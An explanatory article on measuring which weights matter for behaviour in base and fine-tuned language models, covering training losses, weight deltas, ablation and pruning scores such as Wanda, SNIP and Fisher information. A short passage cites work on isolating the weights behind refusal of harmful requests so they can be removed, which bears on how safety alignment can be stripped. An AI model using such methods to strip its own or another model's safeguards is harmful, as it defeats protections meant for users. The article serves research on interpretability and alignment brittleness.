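# Which parameters matter for behaviour in base and fine-tuned language models

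## What does fine-tuning change, and what does it mean for a parameter to matter?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Developers usually train a model in two phases. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning trains the same network further, on far less data, until it follows instructions, declines some requests or works through problems at length. Because the architecture stays the same, every weight in the tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Researchers can therefore subtract one set of weights from the other to see which ones changed, but it is much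 harder to establish whether those are also the weights that matter.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. It adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer $l$ as

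$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l)),$$

where $Z_{l-1}$ is the stream entering the layer, $Z'_l$ the stream between the two blocks, $Z_l$ the stream leaving the layer, and Norm a rescaling step. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

An attention block consists of several *heads* working in parallel. Each head has query and key matrices, which determine the earlier positions it draws on, and value and output matrices, which determine what it takes from them and adds to the stream. An MLP block consists of thousands of *neurons*. In the common design that Sun and colleagues study, each neuron has one column in each of two input matrices and one row in an output matrix. The columns determine how active the neuron is on a given input, and the row is the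 vector it adds to the stream in proportion to that activity. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this additive structure critical for interpretability. An experimenter can remove or replace the contribution of one head or neuron without changing the other weights, although every later component then receives a slightly different input.

### Four kinds of training

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to make the true next tokens more probable. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. One published corpus, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from web pages in the Common Crawl archive (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). A model trained only in this way, called a base model, has no particular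 tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data. The model now trains on prompts paired with example answers, and only the tokens of the answers count. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the standard loss, which in the notation used here is

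$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p_\theta\big(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i, r_i^{(1)},\ldots,r_i^{(j-1)}\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}.$$

$\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $N$ for the number of pairs, $P_i$ for the $i$-th prompt, $R_i$ for its answer, $|R_i|$ for the number of tokens in that answer and $r_i^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th of them. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Ignoring the prompt tokens is a convention, and perhaps not a good one. Across five models and three datasets, Chatterjee and colleagues never got their best average score by ignoring them. In many of their runs, training on the prompts alone improved instruction following over the base model.

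Preference alignment usually starts from the SFT model and uses comparisons, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their DPO loss is

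$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The sum runs over the $|\mathcal{D}|$ comparisons in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that the model in training gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. When training begins from the reference, both ratios equal one and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the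 preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly have the most influence on the weight updates.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, puts an automatic check where RLHF has a reward model. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a program checks it, and training maximises the average of

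$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $v$ is a fixed reward (10 in *Tulu 3*) for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. Roughly 30,000 prompts made up the training set: mathematics problems, and instructions with constraints that a program can verify. Unlike in SFT, nobody supplies a model answer, and the reward can only reinforce answers that the model itself has produced. *Tulu 3* placed this stage after SFT and DPO, but the order can vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a version of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

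### The delta

These later stages have used far less computation than pretraining. OpenAI reported using 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning on its early instruction-following models (cited in Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The gap has since narrowed. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that the scale of such training has kept growing.

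What all this training leaves behind in the network is the *delta*, the tuned weights minus the base weights:

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}.$$

The delta between the base and fine-tuned weights has one entry per weight, and some entries may be exactly zero. If a developer has released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after every stage, researchers can compute a delta for each stage, and these add up to the total. A weight can rise during SFT and fall back during DPO, which leaves its entry in the total delta close to zero even though both stages changed it.

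### Two senses of importance

The delta shows how each weight changed during fine-tuning, but not how much the model's behaviour depends on that weight. Researchers discuss this in terms of a weight's importance, which they define in different ways. Here, *structural importance* means a score computed from the weights alone, such as a weight's absolute size, or its place in the singular value spectrum of its matrix (a breakdown of the matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly it stretches an input along each). *Functional importance* means how much changing the weight changes a specified behaviour. The simplest such change is *ablation*, which sets the weight to zero. Functional importance is defined only for a particular behaviour, scoring method and set of inputs, so a weight may have great functional importance for arithmetic and none for French.

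These are working definitions, and usage in the literature varies. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses "functional importance" for the product of a weight's size and its accumulated gradients, a score that involves no ablation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), "causal importance" concerns whether a component of the weights can be ablated at a given position in the text without damaging the output. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) starts from sensitivity to perturbation, which is the functional sense, and estimates it from weights and gradients. Under the definitions used here, scores computed from weights and gradients are estimates of functional importance. They take less compute than an intervention and can be wrong.

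The distinction is needed because large weights are not reliably the ones that matter. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, tested this in 22 transformers, sixteen for text and six for DNA sequences. In one layer of each model, they zeroed the row of the MLP output matrix with the most extreme activations. They then zeroed, one at a time, the five other rows in that layer that scored highest on a weight-only measure of size. Zeroing one of these large rows raised the model's loss by a median of only 0.11%, while zeroing the row with extreme activations changed it by anything from −0.79% to +699%.

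In 21 of the 22 models, the row with extreme activations was also the largest in its layer, so size helped to identify it. But size did not predict how severe the damage would be, since the effect of the largest row ranged from harmless to catastrophic across models. A second structural measure, how far a row's weights concentrate in a single direction, had essentially no correlation with the damage (0.07).

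### Changed, needed, enough

Three questions about a weight are easy to confuse: whether fine-tuning changed it, whether the behaviour depends on it, and whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A toy model shows how the answers can differ. Let $x$ be 1 when a prompt contains a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be 1 when the prompt is in Latin and 0 otherwise. The model computes $h = b\,x$ and then a refusal score $s = a\,h + c\,u$, and it refuses if $s$ is above 4. The experimenter tests it on harmful requests in English, so $x=1$ and $u=0$. The base model scores 0 and complies, and the tuned model scores 6 and refuses.

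| Weight | Base value | Tuned value | Changed? | Needed for the refusal? | Enough when copied into the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | No | Yes, the score falls to 0 without it | No, the base model already has it |
| $b$ | 0 | 3 | Yes | Yes, the score falls to 0 without it | Yes, the score rises to 6 |
| $c$ | 1 | 6 | Yes, by the most | No | No |

Ranking weights by the size of the delta would pick $c$, which has no effect on the behaviour under test. Ablating each weight in the tuned model would show that $a$ and $b$ are equally *necessary*, but not which of them training had altered. Copying tuned weights into the base model would show that only $b$ is *sufficient*. However, $c$ is irrelevant only on these inputs. It makes the tuned model refuse every prompt in Latin, including harmless ones, and no test in English would reveal this.

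Whether a weight is necessary or sufficient also depends on the rest of the network. The weight $b$ is sufficient only because the base model already contains a working $a$; in a model with $a=0$, copying $b$ would have no effect. If training also raises $d$ from 0 to 5 in an extra term $d\,x$ in the score, the tuned model has a second route to refusal. Either $b$ or $d$ is then enough by itself and neither is necessary, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that a weight does nothing. A large effect does not prove that a weight is specific to refusal either, because removing the weight may ruin all of the model's output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

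There is a further trap in experiments on activations, the numbers a component computes on a particular input. In the toy model, the component with weight $a$ outputs 6 in the tuned model and 0 in the base model. Copying that output across (*activation patching*) makes the base model refuse, and it is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning wrote the refusal into $a$, whose weight never moved. Sun and colleagues devised *Weight Patching* to avoid this mistake. They copy the tuned weights of one head or neuron into the base model, keep the input fixed, and compute

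$$\frac{F(\text{patched base}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

averaged over inputs, where $F$ measures an internal signal associated with the behaviour. A value of 1 means that the signal has returned in full. With the refusal score as $F$, weight $b$ gets 1 and weight $a$ gets 0. In a real network the internal signal stands in for the behaviour, so a high value is evidence of sufficiency for the signal and only indirectly for the text the model goes on to write.

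### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All of this assumes that the two models differ only by fine-tuning, so the base model has to be the true parent of the tuned one. Model names can be misleading about this. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coopshift* that the developers of InternLM2 released both a "base" 7B model and a plain 7B model with additional pretraining, and that the instruction-tuned version descends from the "base" model. Subtracting the plain model instead would put the extra pretraining into the delta with its sign reversed. Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, compares a Llama 3 base model with a Llama 3.1 instruction-tuned model and acknowledges that they belong to different generations. For some models the parent is not public. *Olmo 3* (2025) mentions that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

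Much of the best material therefore comes from fully open model families. The *Olmo 3* release includes checkpoints from every stage of training, and *Represented but misread* follows several lines of fine-tuning from the same OLMo 3 7B base. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) pins each checkpoint to an exact snapshot, which is sensible because files can change while their name stays the same.

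Prompt format is a subtler problem when comparing base and tuned models. Tuned models receive conversations in a *chat template*, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This layout is unfamiliar to a base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts. Using plain text for the base model and the template for the tuned one avoids the gibberish but mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the format. The paper acknowledges this problem in its own comparison and suggests showing the base model a few worked examples in a matching instruction format.

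Other researchers vary the format deliberately. *As a Language Model* (2026) switches the template on and off to separate the two effects. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps the template for the tuned model but matches the wording of its prompts to the base model's, so the prompts still differ in template but not in wording.

Whether a base model or its tuned version does better also depends on the task and the prompt. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt contained no worked examples, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. With examples in the prompt, the tuned models matched or outperformed the base models. On two small grammar tests in *Latent Planning Emerges with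 Scale* (2026), base Qwen3 models were slightly better than their tuned versions at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum. A weight may therefore look important for a task in one model and unimportant in the other simply because the test suits one of them better.

Unequal starting scores especially distort comparisons of ablation results. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and the base model scores 30% while the tuned model scores 80%. An ablation that reduces both to guessing lowers the base model's score by 5 points and the tuned model's by 55, although it completely destroys the ability in both. Dividing each drop in score by the model's original margin over chance helps, but when that margin is only 5 points, the result is mostly noise. Another remedy is to compare the models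 only on questions that both can handle, much as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* does, but this excludes any ability that only the tuned model has.

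## How is the importance of a weight measured?

Ablation is the most direct test of functional importance, but it also takes the most computation. Testing every weight separately takes one pass over the data per weight, plus one for the intact model, as Lee, Ajanthan and Torr point out in *SNIP* (2018). At one second per pass, a model with seven billion weights would take about 220 years to test. Researchers therefore ablate only whole heads and MLP blocks, or a few weights they suspect are important, such as *super weights* (single weights whose removal ruins the model's output). They estimate the importance of everything else with scores that take less computation.

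Most of these scores come from *pruning*, which shrinks a network by deleting weights it can do without. Researchers judge a pruning score by whether the model still works after they delete the lowest-scoring weights. This test gives good evidence about the bottom of the ranking but weaker evidence about the top, which is the part that matters for finding the weights behind a behaviour.

A model with two weights is enough to make the scores disagree:

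$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w=(2,\,0.1), \qquad x=(0.1,\,10), \qquad L=\tfrac12(y-1.2)^2.$$

The output is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, which equals the target, so the loss $L$ is zero. Removing the first weight lowers the output to 1.0 and raises the loss to 0.02. Removing the second lowers the output to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.5. The second weight is a twentieth of the size of the first, but removing it raises the loss 25 times as much.

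### Scores from the weights alone

The easiest score to compute is magnitude, $|w|$, which needs no data. In the example, it ranks the two weights in the wrong order because it ignores their inputs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* to explain why magnitude does badly in large language models, where a few features can be about 100 times larger than a typical one. When they deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B by magnitude, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 46.94%. Magnitude is still much better than choosing weights at random. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla found that random deletion did too badly to fit on the same graph as deletion by magnitude.

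Other structural measures treat the matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

A weight matrix maps an input along $v_k$ to an output along $u_k$, scaled by the singular value $s_k$. Even a matrix of random numbers has a largest singular value, so researchers need a way to tell whether a large one reflects learned structure or noise.

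Random matrix theory supplies one. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and the singular values of a large random matrix stay within limits that depend only on its shape and the spread of its entries. If an $m \times n$ matrix (with $m \le n$) has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts its singular values between

$$\nu_-=\sigma(\sqrt n-\sqrt m) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu_+=\sigma(\sqrt n+\sqrt m).$$

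If the entries of a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its singular values lie approximately between $32\sigma$ and $96\sigma$. A trained matrix with singular values outside this range has probably learned something in the corresponding directions.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (*Small Singular Values Matter*, 2024) applied this test to BERT (an early transformer), a Pythia model with 410 million weights and Llama 3.1 8B. Query matrices departed clearly from the law, while the output matrices of the attention blocks stayed close to it. As a check, they compared each matrix's input directions with the directions in which the layer's real inputs vary. These matched strongly where singular values fell outside the limits and weakly elsewhere.

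They then removed singular values from Pythia, a tenth at a time, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity greatly. In the MLP matrices, though, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. Ranking singular values by size would miss the importance of the smallest ones, but the random-matrix test detects it because these matrices also have outliers below the lower limit.

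Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, but removing them before fine-tuning made almost no difference to the final result. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these small values. However, the comparison is not quite clean, because the network can learn to do without the removed values only if they are removed before fine-tuning.

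The random-looking part of a matrix can also matter. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier in a way that kept its weights close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest fifth of its singular values noticeably reduced its performance, while the same removal hardly affected a normally trained version. Their explanation is that later layers can come to depend on fine details of a nearly random layer's output.

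### Scores that use the inputs

Sun, Liu and colleagues' own score, *Wanda*, corrects the main fault of magnitude by bringing in the inputs. It requires *calibration data*, a small set of texts to run through the model, and a single forward pass. For the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$,

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of the calibration data and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula has a simple justification. Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $-W_{ij}X_j$, and the length of that change is exactly $S_{ij}$.

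In the worked example, Wanda scores the two weights 0.2 and 1.0, which ranks them correctly. Half the square of each score, 0.02 and 0.5, is exactly how much removing that weight increases the loss, but only because this layer is the entire model. In a transformer, later layers process the layer's output and may not use the part that changed. Wanda measures only the change in the layer's output, so using it to rank weights by their effect on behaviour assumes that larger changes in the output lead to larger changes in behaviour.

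Wanda works well as a pruning score. After it was used to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, the model's average accuracy was 54.21%, compared with 46.94% after magnitude pruning. SparseGPT, which takes more computation and also adjusts the surviving weights, reached 54.94%. Sun, Liu and colleagues rank each weight only against the others that feed the same output. This worked better than ranking across a whole layer, even when they scored weights by magnitude alone, so it is safest to compare Wanda scores only within one row of a matrix.

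*ActSVD*, which Wei, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), applies the same idea to directions. It decomposes the layer's outputs $WX$ on the calibration data, where an ordinary decomposition would use $W$ alone. If the columns of $U$ are the top $r$ output directions, then

$$\widehat W=UU^\top W$$

is the matrix of rank at most $r$ that best preserves those outputs. To see the difference, take a matrix with 2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the calibration inputs $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. The matrix's own singular values are 2 and 0.1, so an ordinary decomposition puts the first direction on top. The outputs have lengths 0.2 and 1.0, so ActSVD puts the second on top.

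Wei and colleagues compute both the Wanda and ActSVD scores using only the activations at the answer tokens, not those at the prompt tokens.

### From the layer to the loss

To estimate what a deletion does to the loss, one can use a Taylor expansion. Let $g_i$ be the first derivative of the loss with respect to weight $w_i$, and $H_{ii}$ the second. Setting the weight to zero means changing it by $-w_i$, so

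$$L(w_i{=}0)-L(w_i)=-\,w_i\,g_i+\tfrac12\,w_i^2H_{ii}-\tfrac16\,w_i^3\,\frac{\partial^3L}{\partial w_i^3}+\cdots$$

The *SNIP* score is the size of the first term. Lee and colleagues reach it by multiplying every weight by a switch $c_i$ that is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. The derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, at $c_i=1$, is $w_ig_i$. One forward and one backward pass give this number for all the weights together. Lee and colleagues used SNIP to prune small image classifiers before training began, with a single batch of about a hundred examples. Wei and colleagues adapted it to language models in the form

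$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over calibration examples. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* builds its score from the same two ingredients.

SNIP fails in the worked example because it gives both weights a score of zero. The fit is exact, so the gradient $(y-1.2)\,x$ is zero for both. The second term of the expansion still distinguishes them because it depends on the curvature of the loss. Here $H_{11}=x_1^2=0.01$ and $H_{22}=x_2^2=100$, so the term equals $\tfrac12\cdot0.01\cdot2^2=0.02$ for the first weight and $\tfrac12\cdot100\cdot0.1^2=0.5$ for the second. These are the exact increases in loss from removing each weight, since the expansion of a squared error has no higher terms.

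| Measure | First weight (2) | Second weight (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2 | 0.1 |
| Wanda | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| SNIP | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature term | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Actual rise in loss after removal | 0.02 | 0.5 |

SNIP works somewhat better on real models because they do not fit their data exactly. Suppose the target is 1.0. Removing the first weight now reduces the loss from 0.02 to zero. SNIP gives this weight a score of 0.04, but taking the absolute value discards the sign, which would have shown that the model is better off without the weight. For the second weight, the first-order term predicts that removal will reduce the loss by 0.2, but removing it actually increases the loss by 0.3.

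If we add a second example with the same inputs and a target of 1.4, the two gradients cancel, so a score based on the average gradient would again be zero. Wei and colleagues' version takes absolute values before averaging, and gives the two weights scores of 0.04 and 0.2. These scores rank the weights correctly, but their sizes are wrong.

SNIP scores depend on how well a model fits the calibration data, and a tuned model normally fits instruction data better than its base model does. Tuning can therefore shrink the scores even if the model still relies on the same weights. When comparing the two models, it is safer to rank the weights by score within each model and compare the rankings than to compare raw scores.

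### Curvature and Fisher information

Le Cun and colleagues were using the curvature term to prune networks by 1990. They wanted to predict the damage from many deletions at once. The full calculation requires the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights, which had 6.5 million entries even for their small network for reading handwritten digits, with about 2,600 weights. To simplify the calculation, they ignored the entries for pairs of different weights, dropped the terms beyond the second, and assumed that training had converged, so that the gradient was zero. This leaves $\tfrac12w_i^2H_{ii}$ for each weight, and they showed how to calculate all the $H_{ii}$ with about as much computation as a gradient requires.

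The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until about 800 weights, roughly 30% of the total, had been deleted. Beyond that, the two diverged because the higher-order terms and the interactions between deleted weights became too large to ignore. The assumption that training has converged can also fail in fine-tuning research. A base model is far from a minimum of the loss on chat-formatted instructions, so the gradient term does not vanish.

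Most current work replaces the Hessian with *Fisher information*, which requires only first derivatives:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta^{\top}\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ is the gradient of the log-probability of an output, and the average runs over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Slightly changing a weight with a high Fisher value alters those predictions a lot. In practice, researchers usually take the outputs from a dataset instead, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* that it approximates the Hessian when the model's predictions match the distribution of the data.

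The substitution can fail in the same way SNIP does. If the worked example treats $y$ as the mean of a normal distribution with variance one, the true Fisher values are 0.01 and 100, the same as the second derivatives. The empirical Fisher is zero for both weights because it is computed from the single target, which the model fits perfectly.

Sharma and colleagues found that Fisher information in BERT is highly concentrated in a small share of the weights. Disturbing the top 0.25% of weights changed the shape of the loss around the model about as much as disturbing the top 40%. They also report that a small sample of text gives a reliable estimate. Scores computed from 1% of the WikiText-103 corpus had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from the full corpus for the top 5% of weights. With 0.1% of the corpus, the correlation was 0.76 for the top 5% but only 0.29 for the top 0.25%, so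 small samples are least reliable for the highest-scoring weights.

*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) tested the scores differently, by using them to choose a small set of parameters to train. Scores based on gradients or Fisher information beat a random choice in all four combinations of model and training method, while magnitude beat it in three and Wanda in two. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the gradient-based choice reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for Wanda and 34.2% for magnitude. The parameters most useful to train aren't necessarily the ones the finished model needs, but the results are a reason not to assume that a good pruning score is good for other purposes.

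### Subtracting one ranking from another

A weight with a high importance score on arithmetic problems may be equally important for reading the question or producing grammatical English. One way to find weights specific to arithmetic is to score every weight on two calibration sets, one of arithmetic problems and one of other text, and keep those that rank high on the first but not on the second.

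Suppose four weights score 9, 8, 2 and 1 on arithmetic, and 9, 2, 8 and 1 on general text. The top half for arithmetic contains the first and second weights, and the top half for general text contains the first and third. Taking the second set away from the first leaves only the second weight. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, who used the method to separate the refusal of harmful requests from general ability, the result is

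$$S(p,q)=S^{A}(q)\setminus S^{B}(p),$$

where $S^{A}(q)$ is the top $q$% of weights for behaviour $A$ and $S^{B}(p)$ the top $p$% for behaviour $B$. They rank the weights row by row, as in Wanda. For directions they use a projection: with $\Pi^A$ and $\Pi^B$ projecting onto the top ActSVD directions for each behaviour, they remove $(I-\Pi^B)\,\Pi^A\,W$ from the weights. This is the part of the matrix's output that lies along the directions for $A$, minus whatever also lies along the directions for $B$.

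Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tested set subtraction on mathematics. They computed Wanda scores on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on a test of reading comprehension or general knowledge, then zeroed the weights that ranked in the top group for mathematics but not for the other test. In five models with one to eight billion weights, this destroyed performance on GSM8K and hurt the other tests about as much as zeroing the same number of weights at random. Zeroing the top weights for mathematics without subtraction destroyed performance on all the tests, which shows how much the two rankings overlap.

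In an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion weights, the mathematics-only set contained 1.51% or 1.84% of all weights, depending on the comparison test. These weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. Sets selected using two random samples of at least 100 problems overlapped by roughly 95%. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model) raised scores on GSM8K by 4–17%.

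There is good evidence that these weights are necessary for mathematics and mostly unnecessary for the other tasks. But Christ and colleagues tried cut-offs between 0.01% and 15% and reported the best one for each comparison, so the figure of under 2% is partly a result of tuning. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the network mathematics uses, because the subtraction removes weights that general text needs too. It removes the first weight in the toy example, for instance, although that weight matters as much to arithmetic as any other. The remaining weights are the ones the two tasks don't share, and they would do nothing by themselves.

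### Redundancy and interactions

Like ablating one weight at a time, all these scores can miss weights that can substitute for each other. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example $f(a,b)=a+b-ab$ with $a=b=1$. The output is 1 and stays 1 if either weight alone is set to zero. It falls to 0 only if both are. The first and second derivatives with respect to each weight are also zero, so SNIP and the curvature term, like single ablation, give each weight a score of zero.

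Weights can also interact without being interchangeable. In the worked example, removing both weights costs 0.72, although the separate costs add up to 0.52. The missing 0.2 is $H_{12}w_1w_2$, which comes from one of the Hessian entries that Le Cun and colleagues left out. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found these entries to be large in every problem they examined. They kept the full Hessian and allowed the remaining weights to adjust after each deletion, which leads to a different score:

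$$L_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

They compared three ways of choosing which weight to delete (magnitude, Le Cun and colleagues' score, and their own score) on a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each method chose a different weight. The network could still do the task after losing the weight chosen by their own score, but not after losing either of the others, even with retraining.

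Importance means something different if the other weights can adjust after a weight is deleted. In the worked example, deleting either weight then has no lasting effect on the output, because the remaining weight can grow until the output is 1.2 again. A weight that the network needs in its current state can therefore be easy to replace after a little training. For comparing finished models, the relevant measure is usually importance with the other weights held fixed.

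### Calibration data and rescaling

Every functional score depends on the examples used to compute it. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) describes importance rankings based on activations as biased by the distribution of these examples, the calibration data. The effect can be small on one task and large on another. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT. Average accuracy on commonsense questions varied by only 2.85 points across four choices of calibration data. But the pruned model kept just 0.4% of its original coding score when calibrated on ordinary web text, compared with 52.3% for an equal mix of general text, commonsense, code and mathematics.

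SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to adjust the surviving weights, so not all of that gap comes from the ranking. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so it better isolates the effect of the ranking. With Wanda, the retained coding score went from 1.31% to 14.65% in the same model, and from 8.65% to 46.10% in Qwen2.5 7B. Averages can hide such differences. Four single-source calibration sets gave Wanda-pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B total scores within a point of each other, but their general ability scores differed by up to 7.2 points.

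A different problem is that rescaling weights can change their scores without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the layer before the worked example produces $x_2$, and someone divides the weights producing it by 100 and multiplies $w_2$ by 100. Now $x_2=0.1$ and $w_2=10$, and the output is the same. The first weight used to have the larger magnitude, but now the second does. The second derivative $H_{22}$ falls from 100 to 0.01. The Wanda and SNIP scores and the full curvature term stay the same, because the larger weight offsets the smaller input or derivative.

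Wanda scores still depend on how a layer's output is scaled. If all of a layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold to compensate, the first layer's scores grow tenfold, which distorts any comparison between layers. In an attention head, one can also mix the rows of the value matrix and undo the mixing in the output matrix, which changes every entry in both matrices but leaves the head's output the same. Any score for individual entries therefore depends on which of these equivalent matrices the model happens to use, and so does the result of ablating a single weight. Ji and colleagues point out that scaling the output of the entire head avoids the problem, since the effect does not depend on how the head represents its work internally. Some of the delta between two sets of weights could also consist of changes like these, which have no effect on behaviour.

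### The geometry of the loss in Pythia-1B

Curvature is measured close to the trained weights, whereas ablation moves the weights far from their trained values. Ji and colleagues tested whether the two measures agree in Pythia-1B, an open pretrained language model with 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks). They measured every component at all 154 published training checkpoints.

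Their wider aim was to connect ablation with *singular learning theory*, which describes a trained network by the shape of the loss around it. Its main quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ decreases, so a higher $\lambda$ means that the data constrain more directions in weight space. If the data determine all $d$ weights, $\lambda=d/2$. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is ½ rather than 1 because the two weights can change together without changing the output.

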